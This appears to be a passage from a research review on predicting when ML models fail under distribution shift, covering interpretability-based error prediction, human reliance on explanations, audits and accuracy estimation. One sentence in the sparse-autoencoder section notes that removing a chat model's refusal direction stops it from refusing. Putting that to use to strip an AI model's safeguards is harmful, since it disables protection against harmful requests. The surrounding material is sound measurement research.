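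Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which may be rare or expensive to collect. But counterfactual simulation is slow because it reruns the model for every familiar prompt.

### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks:

- Indirect object: name the person who is not repeated.
- PriceTag: say whether a price lies between two others.
- RAVEL: name the country that a city is in.
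- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP: refuse to identify passages from the Harry Potter books, after an instruction to pretend not to know them.

They compared the methods with two existing ones, a confidence score and an ordinary probe. A confidence score is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own answer. An ordinary probe is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, typically at the last word of the prompt. It uses these activations without evidence that they cause the answer.

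The results are AUC-ROC values. AUC-ROC is another name for the AUC, which here measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. On familiar prompts, no method was best for every task:

| Task | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
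| RAVEL | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

For the unfamiliar prompts, the researchers changed the wording or format but not the task. The model's own accuracy fell by between 1 and 27 percentage points. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The results for seven of the changes were:

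| Task and change | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL, prompt partly in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
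| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Both tables show the best of several versions of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation, but an assessor would not know in advance which version to use. On the longer Harry Potter passages, one version of the confidence score had an AUC-ROC of 0.931 and another 0.592. When the researchers reworded the question, the version that had done best on the longer passages fell to 0.491, slightly worse than chance.

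Ordinary probes lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. On the indirect-object task, an ordinary probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444 when the researchers reworded the question. A probe trained in the same way on the located variable still scored 0.665. This suggests that the choice of activations mattered, as well as how counterfactual simulation uses them.

Counterfactual simulation also had a larger advantage over confidence scores when the model was less accurate. In the RAVEL task, the prompt gave two example cities with their countries and then asked about a third. When both examples were in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence scores and counterfactual simulation predicted its mistakes almost equally well (0.933 and 0.932). When both were in Suriname, the model was 72% accurate, and the best confidence score predicted its mistakes less well (0.739), while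 counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

The advantage was smaller for MMLU. The researchers' hypothesis covered how the model selects an option but not how it works out an answer in law or algebra, so many mistakes could arise outside the steps they were checking. They argue that even partial knowledge can improve predictions, and it improved those for the misleading extra option from 0.770 to 0.810.

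### Whether an explanation must be causally correct

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. The bracket experiments seem to contradict this, because some heads were associated with the nesting rule while working against it. Both findings could be right, because a sign that distinguishes one network from another may not show which of a single network's answers are wrong.

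Relying on a feature that merely accompanies a behaviour carries the same risk as relying on a shortcut. The ordinary probe for the indirect-object task had probably learned such a feature, since it was useful on familiar prompts but not on reworded ones.

Li and colleagues could check their correlation because they had 270 networks and knew what each did on unfamiliar strings. An assessor usually has one model and does not know what it will do in the new setting. Unless someone has trained many similar models, she has little reason to trust a correlation between a head and a rule. If she has access to the model's activations, she can test whether a feature causes its answers.

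Features that causally affect a model's answers may not be good predictors of whether those answers are right. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the model's answers but predicted their correctness poorly. The model probably computed these features correctly whether or not its final answer was right. Similarly, a sepsis score may depend on a patient's temperature, but checking that the model has read the temperature correctly will not reveal a mistake in a later step.

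The bracket networks also show that causal tests on familiar inputs can be misleading, because removing a pattern affected familiar and unfamiliar strings differently. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem because it tests activations from the new prompt, although it inserts them into familiar prompts.

An explanation can therefore predict well without being causally correct. But an assessor who knows that a feature causes the behaviour has better reason to expect the prediction to hold on untested inputs.

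### Known tasks and small models

Li and colleagues knew both possible rules in advance and could generate strings that distinguished them, so they knew what to look for in the attention weights. They accept that this is harder in realistic settings, where nobody has a list of the rules a model might follow. Even in the bracket task, the absence of hierarchical heads in one-layer networks correctly indicated that these networks would not follow the nesting rule, but it did not indicate that some would use the first symbol instead.

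Huang and colleagues relied on mechanisms that other researchers had already worked out. They also chose unfamiliar prompts that left the correct way of solving the task unchanged, so they did not test concept shift, where the relation between input and outcome changes. Counterfactual simulation checks whether a model still works in its usual way, but not whether that way still gives the right answer. If a hospital begins to order blood cultures for every fever, a sepsis model may process the orders exactly as before, and counterfactual simulation would not reveal a problem.

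There is little evidence about larger models. On familiar RAVEL prompts with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.877, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have needed too much computing power. A confidence score reached 0.898 on that model, so counterfactual simulation might have had little to add. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder in large models, where individual attention heads matter less.

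Some researchers have begun to apply the idea to other kinds of model. *Inside-Out* (2026) uses circuits in vision transformers, which process images, to choose between models before deployment and to monitor them afterwards, without needing correct labels for the new images. Li and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which Gurnee and others inspected a language model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it would fail, and confirmed the prediction by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model.

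### Features that depend on the data used to find them

When researchers do not already know the mechanism, they often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A person then reads the texts that activate each feature and tries to say what it represents.

The dictionary's contents depend on the text that researchers use to train it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two sparse autoencoders on the activations of a small chat model, one using web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. They then tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction stops a model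 from refusing.

A single feature from the autoencoder trained on conversations matched the refusal direction better than 32 features from the one trained on web text. The most important features from conversations responded to the end of harmful or harmless requests. Those from web text were harder to interpret, and one often responded to line breaks in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues think the difference arises because harmful requests are rare in web text, so using one of the autoencoder's 32,768 features for them would have helped little in training.

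An assessor who had only the autoencoder trained on web text might have concluded that the model had no clear mechanism for refusing requests. She could make a similar mistake with an autoencoder trained on data from a model's original setting, if an important feature is rare there and common in the new setting.

Kissane and colleagues call their results preliminary. They studied one model with half a billion weights and trained one autoencoder on each kind of text. They also treated the refusal direction as the correct answer, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) that refusal involves more than a single direction.

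### Three standards for an interpretation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, alongside tests of their outputs, if its claims met three standards:

- Falsifiable: a specific test could show that the claim is wrong.
- Reproducible: the method finds the same mechanism each time, and the interpretation still holds on new kinds of input.
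- Predictive: the claim implies what the model will do under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

They illustrate the need for these standards with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to make the doctor male or female. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is choosing a gender based on the profession, or it might represent men. Every example in the training data fits both interpretations.

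Researchers can test the two interpretations on a sentence that says the doctor is a woman. If the neuron represents doctors, it should be active, and if it represents men, it should not. By stating these predictions before running the model, researchers can find out which interpretation is wrong, which they couldn't do by only describing the neuron's activity on the training data.

Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of method currently meets all three standards:

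| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their outputs on concepts that experts chose, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. The ratings are judgements about whole families of methods, and individual studies can do better or worse. The rating of attention patterns seems too harsh, because in the bracket experiments Li and colleagues defined a hierarchical head precisely enough that the prediction could have failed, and it usually succeeded. The rating of probes as reproducible seems generous, because the ordinary probe for the indirect-object task did worse than chance when the researchers reworded the question.

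## Whether explanations help people judge when to rely on a system

In hospitals and courts, a person usually makes the final decision and is supposed to notice when the AI system is wrong. If users can notice its mistakes, a system may be safe enough in a new setting even though it makes more of them there. Developers often show an explanation with each output to help users spot mistakes. But even a correct explanation will not help a user who misreads it or has no time to read it.

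### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct outputs and override its wrong ones. Following a wrong output is over-reliance, and overriding a correct one is under-reliance. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call these mistakes overtrust and undertrust.

The average accuracy of people working with a system does not show how well they do this. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the system's accuracy, a the share of its right outputs that the user follows, and o the share of its wrong outputs that she follows. Then

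accuracy with the system = qa + (1 − q)(1 − o).

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. One doctor always follows it, so she is also right 90% of the time. A second doctor follows 95% of its right outputs and 55% of its wrong ones, so her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. If the system's accuracy falls to 60% at a new hospital and both doctors behave as before, the first will be right 60% of the time and the second 75%.

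An assessor therefore needs to know what people do when the system is wrong, preferably on inputs unlike those it was built on.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression that, in its simplest version, added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's estimate. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

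In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then estimated the prices of twelve more. A comparison group had no model. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it did not account for this imbalance. The researchers had invented one of these flats, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate.

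People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates, so they understood something about it. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-feature black box, although following it would have made them more accurate. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see a model's workings stayed closer to its inflated estimate than people who could not.

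The other unusual flat was a real one with two bathrooms, so the researchers could compare people's estimates with its actual price. People who had a model made less accurate estimates than those who had none, and seeing how the model worked made their estimates even less accurate. A second experiment with 750 people, which scaled the prices down to typical US levels, had much the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people guessed the price of every flat before they saw the model, and then revised their guesses. This time, seeing the model's workings did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layouts in the earlier experiments, and that guessing first had made people look at the flat itself. Earlier participants also had to predict the model's estimate, which might have anchored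 them to a high price.

The fourth experiment tested the first of these explanations on 800 people, without asking them to predict the model's estimate. Some saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. Among people who saw no warning, those shown the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated estimates, as before. People who saw the warning departed further from those estimates, and seeing the workings made no significant difference to how far.

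This fits the idea that the numbers distracted people. But the warning also included instructions for dealing with the odd layout, so it might have helped even if distraction had not been the problem.

The explanations in these experiments were faithful because they were the model's own weights. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a faithful explanation will help users catch mistakes.

### Young defendants and short biographies

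Liu and colleagues tested people on cases from outside the range of a system's training data. They used three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying a person's profession from a short online biography. They trained the systems for the first two tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and the system for the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters. The cases outside the training range were younger defendants and shorter biographies.

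For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table compares the accuracy of people without help to that of the system alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | System, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | System, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
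| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Other groups had help during training, during the test or both. Some saw static explanations, which highlighted the features that most influenced the prediction. Others had interactive explanations, which let them edit the input, for example by changing a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

On familiar cases, every group did worse than the system alone. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but no group did significantly better than the system.

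In the release task, people agreed with the system's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising a system's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the same drop occurred among people who never saw the predictions and could agree with them only by coincidence. So at least part of the drop must have come from how people judge young defendants rather than from spotting the system's mistakes.

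Interactive explanations did not reduce overtrust compared with static ones. In the release task, overtrust was highest among people who had interactive explanations throughout, though not significantly higher than among those who had static ones throughout. Yet people found the interactive version more useful in both tasks about defendants. Those who used it were also more likely to say that age had influenced them in the release task, and that race and sex had influenced them in the reoffending task.

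No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation but cannot show whether an explanation is better than a prediction alone.

In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied reliance under covariate shift, where the inputs change. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that people in that study relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for defendants, but their profession task suggests a possible reason for Chiang and Yin's result. In that task, people agreed with the system slightly more on unfamiliar biographies, perhaps because these were too short for people to be confident in their own answers. Someone who finds a case difficult may turn to the system without considering that the case may be difficult for the system too.

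This would be a serious problem in a hospital that adopts a system because its staff lack experience with a condition. The staff would be most inclined to follow the system for the patients they know least about, and nobody may have tested it on those patients.

### Why people misread explanations

People often read their own reasons into an explanation, and Cinà and colleagues warn that doctors may do this with heat maps. According to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, the AI ethicist Melissa McCradden and the lawyer Ian Stedman argue that clinicians typically take a heat map for an explanation. McCradden says new evidence shows that these displays might nudge clinicians towards less accurate decisions when the tool is wrong.

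A highlight in a sensible place is weak evidence if it also appears when the system is wrong. Suppose a system is right about 70% of scans, and its heat map highlights the expected organ in 90% of the cases it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. The probability that it is right, given a highlight in the expected place, is

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 72%.

A doctor should be hardly more confident than before. A user who sees one heat map at a time cannot learn the 90% and 80% figures, but an auditor could measure them on scans with known diagnoses.

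People can also reject a good prediction because its explanation seems wrong. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, one person objected that the system treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because the consequences could be dire. The pattern may have been real, but the participant could not check this.

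People may also mistake a detailed explanation for a sign that the system is reliable. Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people agreed with a system more often when its predictions came with explanations. The experiments with flats support this less clearly. In the first, people who could see how the two-feature model worked reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box reported in theirs, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

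Test results can mislead users in a similar way. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that laypeople's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy they observed in use. A hospital that tells its staff only the accuracy from the original tests may therefore lead them to trust the model too much in a new setting.

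Finally, users may lack the time to check an explanation, though time alone does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues set no time limit, and people with interactive explanations spent about 12 minutes on the task, compared with 7 for the others, without becoming more accurate.

### What doctors expect to go wrong

For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten US doctors about a hypothetical system that recommended drug doses. The doctors foresaw several of the problems that arise when a system is used outside its validated context: its data might not reflect the diversity of patients or local conditions, its advice might lag behind new guidelines, and errors in patients' records would lead to errors in its recommendations.

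All ten also worried that doctors would follow the system without thinking, which could count as negligence if a patient came to harm. One imagined treating a patient's chest pain as reflux because the computer suggested it, and missing a heart attack. Another said that on a busy day it would be "very tempting" not to think any more.

Nine of the ten doctors said they would start with the patient's details and use the system's recommendation as a final check. Most would disregard it if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. A doctor who does this makes the same decisions she would make without the system. This avoids over-reliance, but it also prevents the system from correcting her mistakes.

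A flawed explanation could also undermine trust in accurate information. One doctor said that if the system's reasoning left out a drug's known risk, they would doubt everything else on the screen. The doctors did not distinguish the recommendation from the rest of the display, even though the researchers had told them that some of the information did not come from the AI.

*It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 interviews with US doctors about a similar tool and concludes that uncertainty over liability would lead doctors to avoid it. Its title quotes a doctor from the 2025 study, so the two sets of interviews probably overlap. Doctors in both studies described what they would do with an imaginary tool, and they might behave differently on a busy ward.

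Explanations may increase a doctor's legal risk. *Explainability matters* (2025) analyses liability for an explainable system that it calls an "AI Colleague". Under its proposed standard, a doctor's liability depends on whether another doctor in similar circumstances could have identified the system's error. The standard would reward doctors who catch mistakes, but if explanations do not make mistakes easier to catch, it could hold doctors responsible for errors they had little chance of noticing.

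### Warnings and first guesses

The clearest improvement in these experiments came from warning people about the unusual flats. A warning works only if someone can identify unusual cases in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the unusual flats by hand, but they suggest that developers could train a second model to detect such cases.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports that existing methods could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar datasets of images, sound and movement with high accuracy. When participants in an online study saw a confidence score based on this information, they trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. The study does not show how often the score leads people to the right decision.

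Both kinds of warning are based on the inputs, so they can miss a change in what an input means, such as one caused by a new policy on blood cultures. Staff may also start to ignore the warnings in a hospital where most patients differ from those in the training data, because they would see one on nearly every case.

Asking users to make their own judgement first may also help. In the third experiment with flats, people who did so were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes when they could see its workings than when they could not. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to guess first, and the third experiment differed from the others in several ways. The doctors whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed already planned to judge each case first, but many also planned to ignore any disagreement. To benefit, those doctors would need a reason to reconsider a case when the system disagrees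 with them.

The evidence for teaching people how a system works is weaker. Liu and colleagues gave some groups explanations of five or six examples before the test. In the two tasks about defendants, no combination of explanations in training and testing made people significantly more accurate than people who had no help. In the profession task, help during the test improved accuracy on familiar cases, but interactive explanations worked no better than static ones. Longer training might work better, since five or six examples give people little chance to learn where a system fails.

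Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they did not test this. Hiding them might reduce distraction, but a user who has not noticed anything odd about a case has little reason to ask.

### Users and auditors

These results mostly concern users who must act on the one case in front of them. Developers, auditors and procurement teams can study many cases before anyone relies on the system, change its inputs, ask how the new setting differs from the validated one, and reject the system or restrict its use. They may therefore find an explanation useful even if it would distract a user.

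In the experiments with flats, seeing the model's weights helped the researchers predict a mistake but made users worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew it would overprice a small flat with three bathrooms. They say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) write that developers are the main users of explanation tools and use them mostly to debug their models. They add that few deployed systems show explanations to end users and that evidence for the explanations' effectiveness is mixed.

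But auditors can fail too. Adebayo and colleagues asked people to rate dog breed classifiers, much as an auditor would, and explanations alone did not lead them to reject the faulty models. The researchers who invented the flats understood their model completely and were looking for a way to make it fail. An auditor with less expertise, a more complex model or less reason for suspicion might miss the problem.

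Nearly all the participants in the experiments on flats, defendants and biographies were laypeople recruited online, and the models were linear. Liu and colleagues accept that their participants do not represent judges. Experts may react differently. In an earlier study they cite, novices at a quiz game trusted an AI system more than experts did when the display included visualisations. The results also may not carry over to a language model that explains its answers in fluent prose, which people could find more persuasive than a list of weights.

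An assessor can sometimes spare users from having to interpret explanations. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, content moderators decide in advance which kinds of cases the model may handle, instead of judging each output. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis model that relies on culture orders. If the assessor learns that one ward orders cultures for every fever, she can switch off the alerts there. A doctor who saw "culture ordered" beside a patient's score would need to know about both the ward's routine and the model's training data to conclude that the alerts shouldn't be relied on in that ward.

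According to the paper on conditional delegation, people will probably find it harder to identify where a model is trustworthy when the data are unfamiliar, because the model's behaviour is likely to be more spurious there. Such restrictions may therefore need testing in the new setting as well. The hospital could run the model silently on the wards where the assessor expects it to work and check whether its alerts are correct before asking doctors to rely on them.

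## Turning an explanation into an estimate of risk

To decide whether to run a model silently, limit it to certain wards or reject it, a hospital needs a rough estimate of how often the model would be wrong there. An explanation can change the assessor's existing estimate, though it rarely provides one directly. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of that change.

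### How an audit changes the estimate

Take an invented case. A hospital is considering a tool that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool relies on a shortcut that will fail there. If it does, it will miss 30% of pneumonia cases, and if it does not, it will miss 5%. The expected miss rate is

0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 5% = 12.5%.

An auditor then looks for a shortcut using heat maps and similar explanations. Audits of this kind detect 70% of shortcuts and raise a false alarm for 10% of tools that have none. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a shortcut becomes

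(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 12.5%,

which matches the earlier 12.5% only by coincidence. The numerator is the chance that the tool has a shortcut and the auditor misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the tool has none and the auditor correctly finds nothing. The expected miss rate falls to 0.125 × 30% + 0.875 × 5%, or about 8.1%. If the auditor raises an alarm, the same rule gives a 75% chance of a shortcut and an expected miss rate of about 23.8%.

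Now suppose the audit detects only 20% of shortcuts and raises false alarms as often as before.

| Audit | Result | Chance of a shortcut | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 12.5% |
| Detects 70% | Clean | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Detects 70% | Alarm | 75% | 23.8% |
| Detects 20% | Clean | 27.6% | 11.9% |
| Detects 20% | Alarm | 46.2% | 16.5% |

A clean result from the weaker audit hardly changes the risk estimate, even though the hospital might receive the same reassuring heat maps from either audit. The assessor has to know the explanation method's error rates to decide how much weight to give a clean audit.

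An audit helps only if it can change what the hospital does. It does not make the tool any safer, and the expected miss rate, averaged over clean results and alarms, is still 12.5%. Suppose radiologists miss 15% of cases without the tool. Without an audit, the hospital would adopt the tool if it considered only missed cases. With the better audit, it would adopt the tool after a clean result and keep its current practice after an alarm. This would lower the expected miss rate to about 10%, or about 25 fewer missed cases per 1,000, compared with only two fewer for the weaker audit.

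### How often audits find shortcuts

Few researchers have measured these error rates. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained ten networks to recognise sounds. For five of them, every training clip of one class also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause. Four of these five networks learned to use the second sound as a shortcut. The network for liquid sounds, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 85% when the clips of liquids included a woman speaking and 58% when they did not.

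The audit kept the 10% of each clip that most influenced the network and used six audio-language models to describe it. Another language model then picked out the concepts that recurred in each class. The audit identified three of the four shortcuts. For birds recorded in wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", so an auditor would have had to listen to the clips to identify the wind. It raised no false alarms for the six networks that had not learned to rely on the second sound.

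The detection rate was three in four, but with so few networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%, a range that includes both the better and the weaker audit in the example. The false alarm rate could be as high as 39%. Bolaños and colleagues also knew which sounds to look for. One network without a planted shortcut seemed to rely on a "beep" and an "explosion" to recognise applause, and an auditor who didn't know that no shortcut had been planted might have raised an alarm.

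*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its method detected 79% of shortcuts with no false positives, but these too were shortcuts that the researchers had added to the data. Detection rates are probably lower for shortcuts that nobody suspects. People in the study by Adebayo and colleagues often failed to act on such shortcuts. An assessor with enough computing power could measure the detection rate for her own kind of model by planting shortcuts in several copies and asking an auditor to find them without knowing where they are.

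### Testing on local patients

The main rival to an audit is a test on the hospital's own patients. If a tool misses a share p of pneumonia cases, the chance that it catches all of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tool that catches all of 60 pneumonia cases probably misses fewer than 5%, and one that catches all of 300 probably misses fewer than 1%. Patients without pneumonia do not count towards n.

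The assessor in the example needs less precision, because she only has to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 30%. Suppose she tests the tool on 20 patients with pneumonia and concludes that it has a shortcut if it misses three or more. This test would detect a shortcut 96% of the time and raise a false alarm 8% of the time, so it would be better than the better audit on both measures. Even five pneumonia cases with no misses would lower the chance of a shortcut from 30% to 8.5%, which is further than a clean audit lowers it.

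A local test is therefore usually the better choice when the condition is common and the hospital soon learns whether each patient has it. If the hospital has old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, the test may take little more time than running the tool. It also catches failures unrelated to shortcuts, such as errors caused by poor images, and doesn't require access to the tool's internals.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a developer's own test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. The cases therefore have to come from the new setting.

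A hospital with only a few local cases may do better to study the existing model's mistakes than to train a new model. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses an audit model, which is trained on local cases to predict when the existing model is likely to be right. The audit model has to estimate only one number if the existing model is equally reliable for everyone, or only a simple trend if reliability falls steadily as one variable rises. A flexible new model trained on the same few cases might instead learn patterns that are there by chance.

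Local tests are impractical for very rare diseases and for outcomes that take years to appear, and a silent test would not have exposed the danger of the asthma pattern. An explanation is more useful in these cases because there is less other evidence to rely on.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A hospital often has plenty of records from its own patients before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. Researchers call such data unlabelled. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe a way to estimate a model's accuracy from them, called average thresholded confidence:

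1. Run the model on labelled cases from the original setting and record its confidence in each answer, such as the probability it gives to the class it chose.
2. Find the model's error rate on these cases.
3. Set a threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate.
4. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the new setting.
5. Take the share of these cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

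For example, a model might get 80 of 1,000 original cases wrong and have a confidence below 0.71 in exactly 80 cases. These don't have to be the cases it got wrong, because only the totals have to match. If its confidence is below 0.71 in 150 of 1,000 cases at a new hospital, the estimated error rate there is 15%.

In most of the tests by Garg and colleagues, the estimates were within about six percentage points of the true accuracy on average. They were much worse when a familiar class contained unfamiliar subtypes. Across four sets of such tests, the average error of one of the better versions of the method ranged from 7 to 18 points.

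Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a tool reports pneumonia whenever it sees a cloudy patch on the lung. In the original data, half the patients had pneumonia, and the patch appeared in 80% of them and in 10% of the others. At a new hospital, 24% of X-rays show the patch. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Pneumonia is rarer but looks the same (label shift). Then 20% of patients have it, and the tool misses 20% of them.
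- An X-ray with or without a patch is as likely to mean pneumonia as before (covariate shift). Then 35% of patients have it, and the tool misses 39% of them.

The X-rays are the same in both cases, so nobody can choose between these miss rates without knowing something else about the hospital.

The method can still work for some models that rely on shortcuts. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model that used one genuine feature and one shortcut. The method estimated accuracy correctly when they changed only how often the shortcut agreed with the right answer. But it overestimated accuracy when they reduced the largest values of the genuine feature, which would be like a hospital seeing no patients with very clear signs of disease.

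Newer methods improve on this one but still make large errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a model's confidence is a poor guide under distribution shift because the shift can distort its answers and its confidence together. They therefore compare the model's answers with a blend of its own predictions and those of a general-purpose image model. Over 18 sets of tests, their method was off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a version of average thresholded confidence. Its average error in the worst set was 12.4 points, compared with 19.5 for the older method.

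The older method did worst on distorted versions of a well-known collection of small photographs. Garg and colleagues had found an average error of only about five points on similar images. The difference may be partly due to the models, since Li, Zhao and colleagues included some saved at various stages of training. An assessor cannot assume that a method's published error will hold for her own model.

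Estimating a miss rate is harder than estimating overall accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's confidence separately for each class, so that a common class does not hide problems with a rare one. In tests on photographs and skin lesions, their combined method was off by 3.1 points for accuracy but 15.8 points for sensitivity, the share of cases a model catches. On a task with ten classes, the sensitivity error was 9.5 points. An error of 16 points could make a tool that misses 30% of cases appear to miss only 14%, which would seem slightly better than the radiologists in the example.

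Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed their method for changes in scanners and imaging procedures. They warn that it may fail if the patients differ or if doctors define the disease differently, and they recommend checking it against a small labelled sample after a severe shift.

High confidence can also be misleading. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* that a model may be confident in every answer while using only a few of the possible classes. A pneumonia tool that confidently called every X-ray clear would be an extreme case. The researchers compared 12 measures and found that those combining confidence with the variety of a model's answers generally predicted accuracy best.

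Another approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, much like recalculating an error rate by age group. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this usually assumes the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. It also notes that a change in population can coincide with faults in the data. For instance, a hospital might have older patients and also record temperatures in a different unit.

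If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no method that uses inputs alone can detect the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that anything computed from the inputs, including a model's confidence, stays the same. In the paper's simulations of such changes, none of its monitoring measures moved.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

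An estimate of overall accuracy does not show which patients are at risk. Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to flag individual inputs unlike those the model was built on, so that a person can handle them. Some flag an input if the model's confidence is low, while others measure the input's distance from the training data. For example, a pneumonia tool built on adult X-rays might flag a child's X-ray for a radiologist to read.

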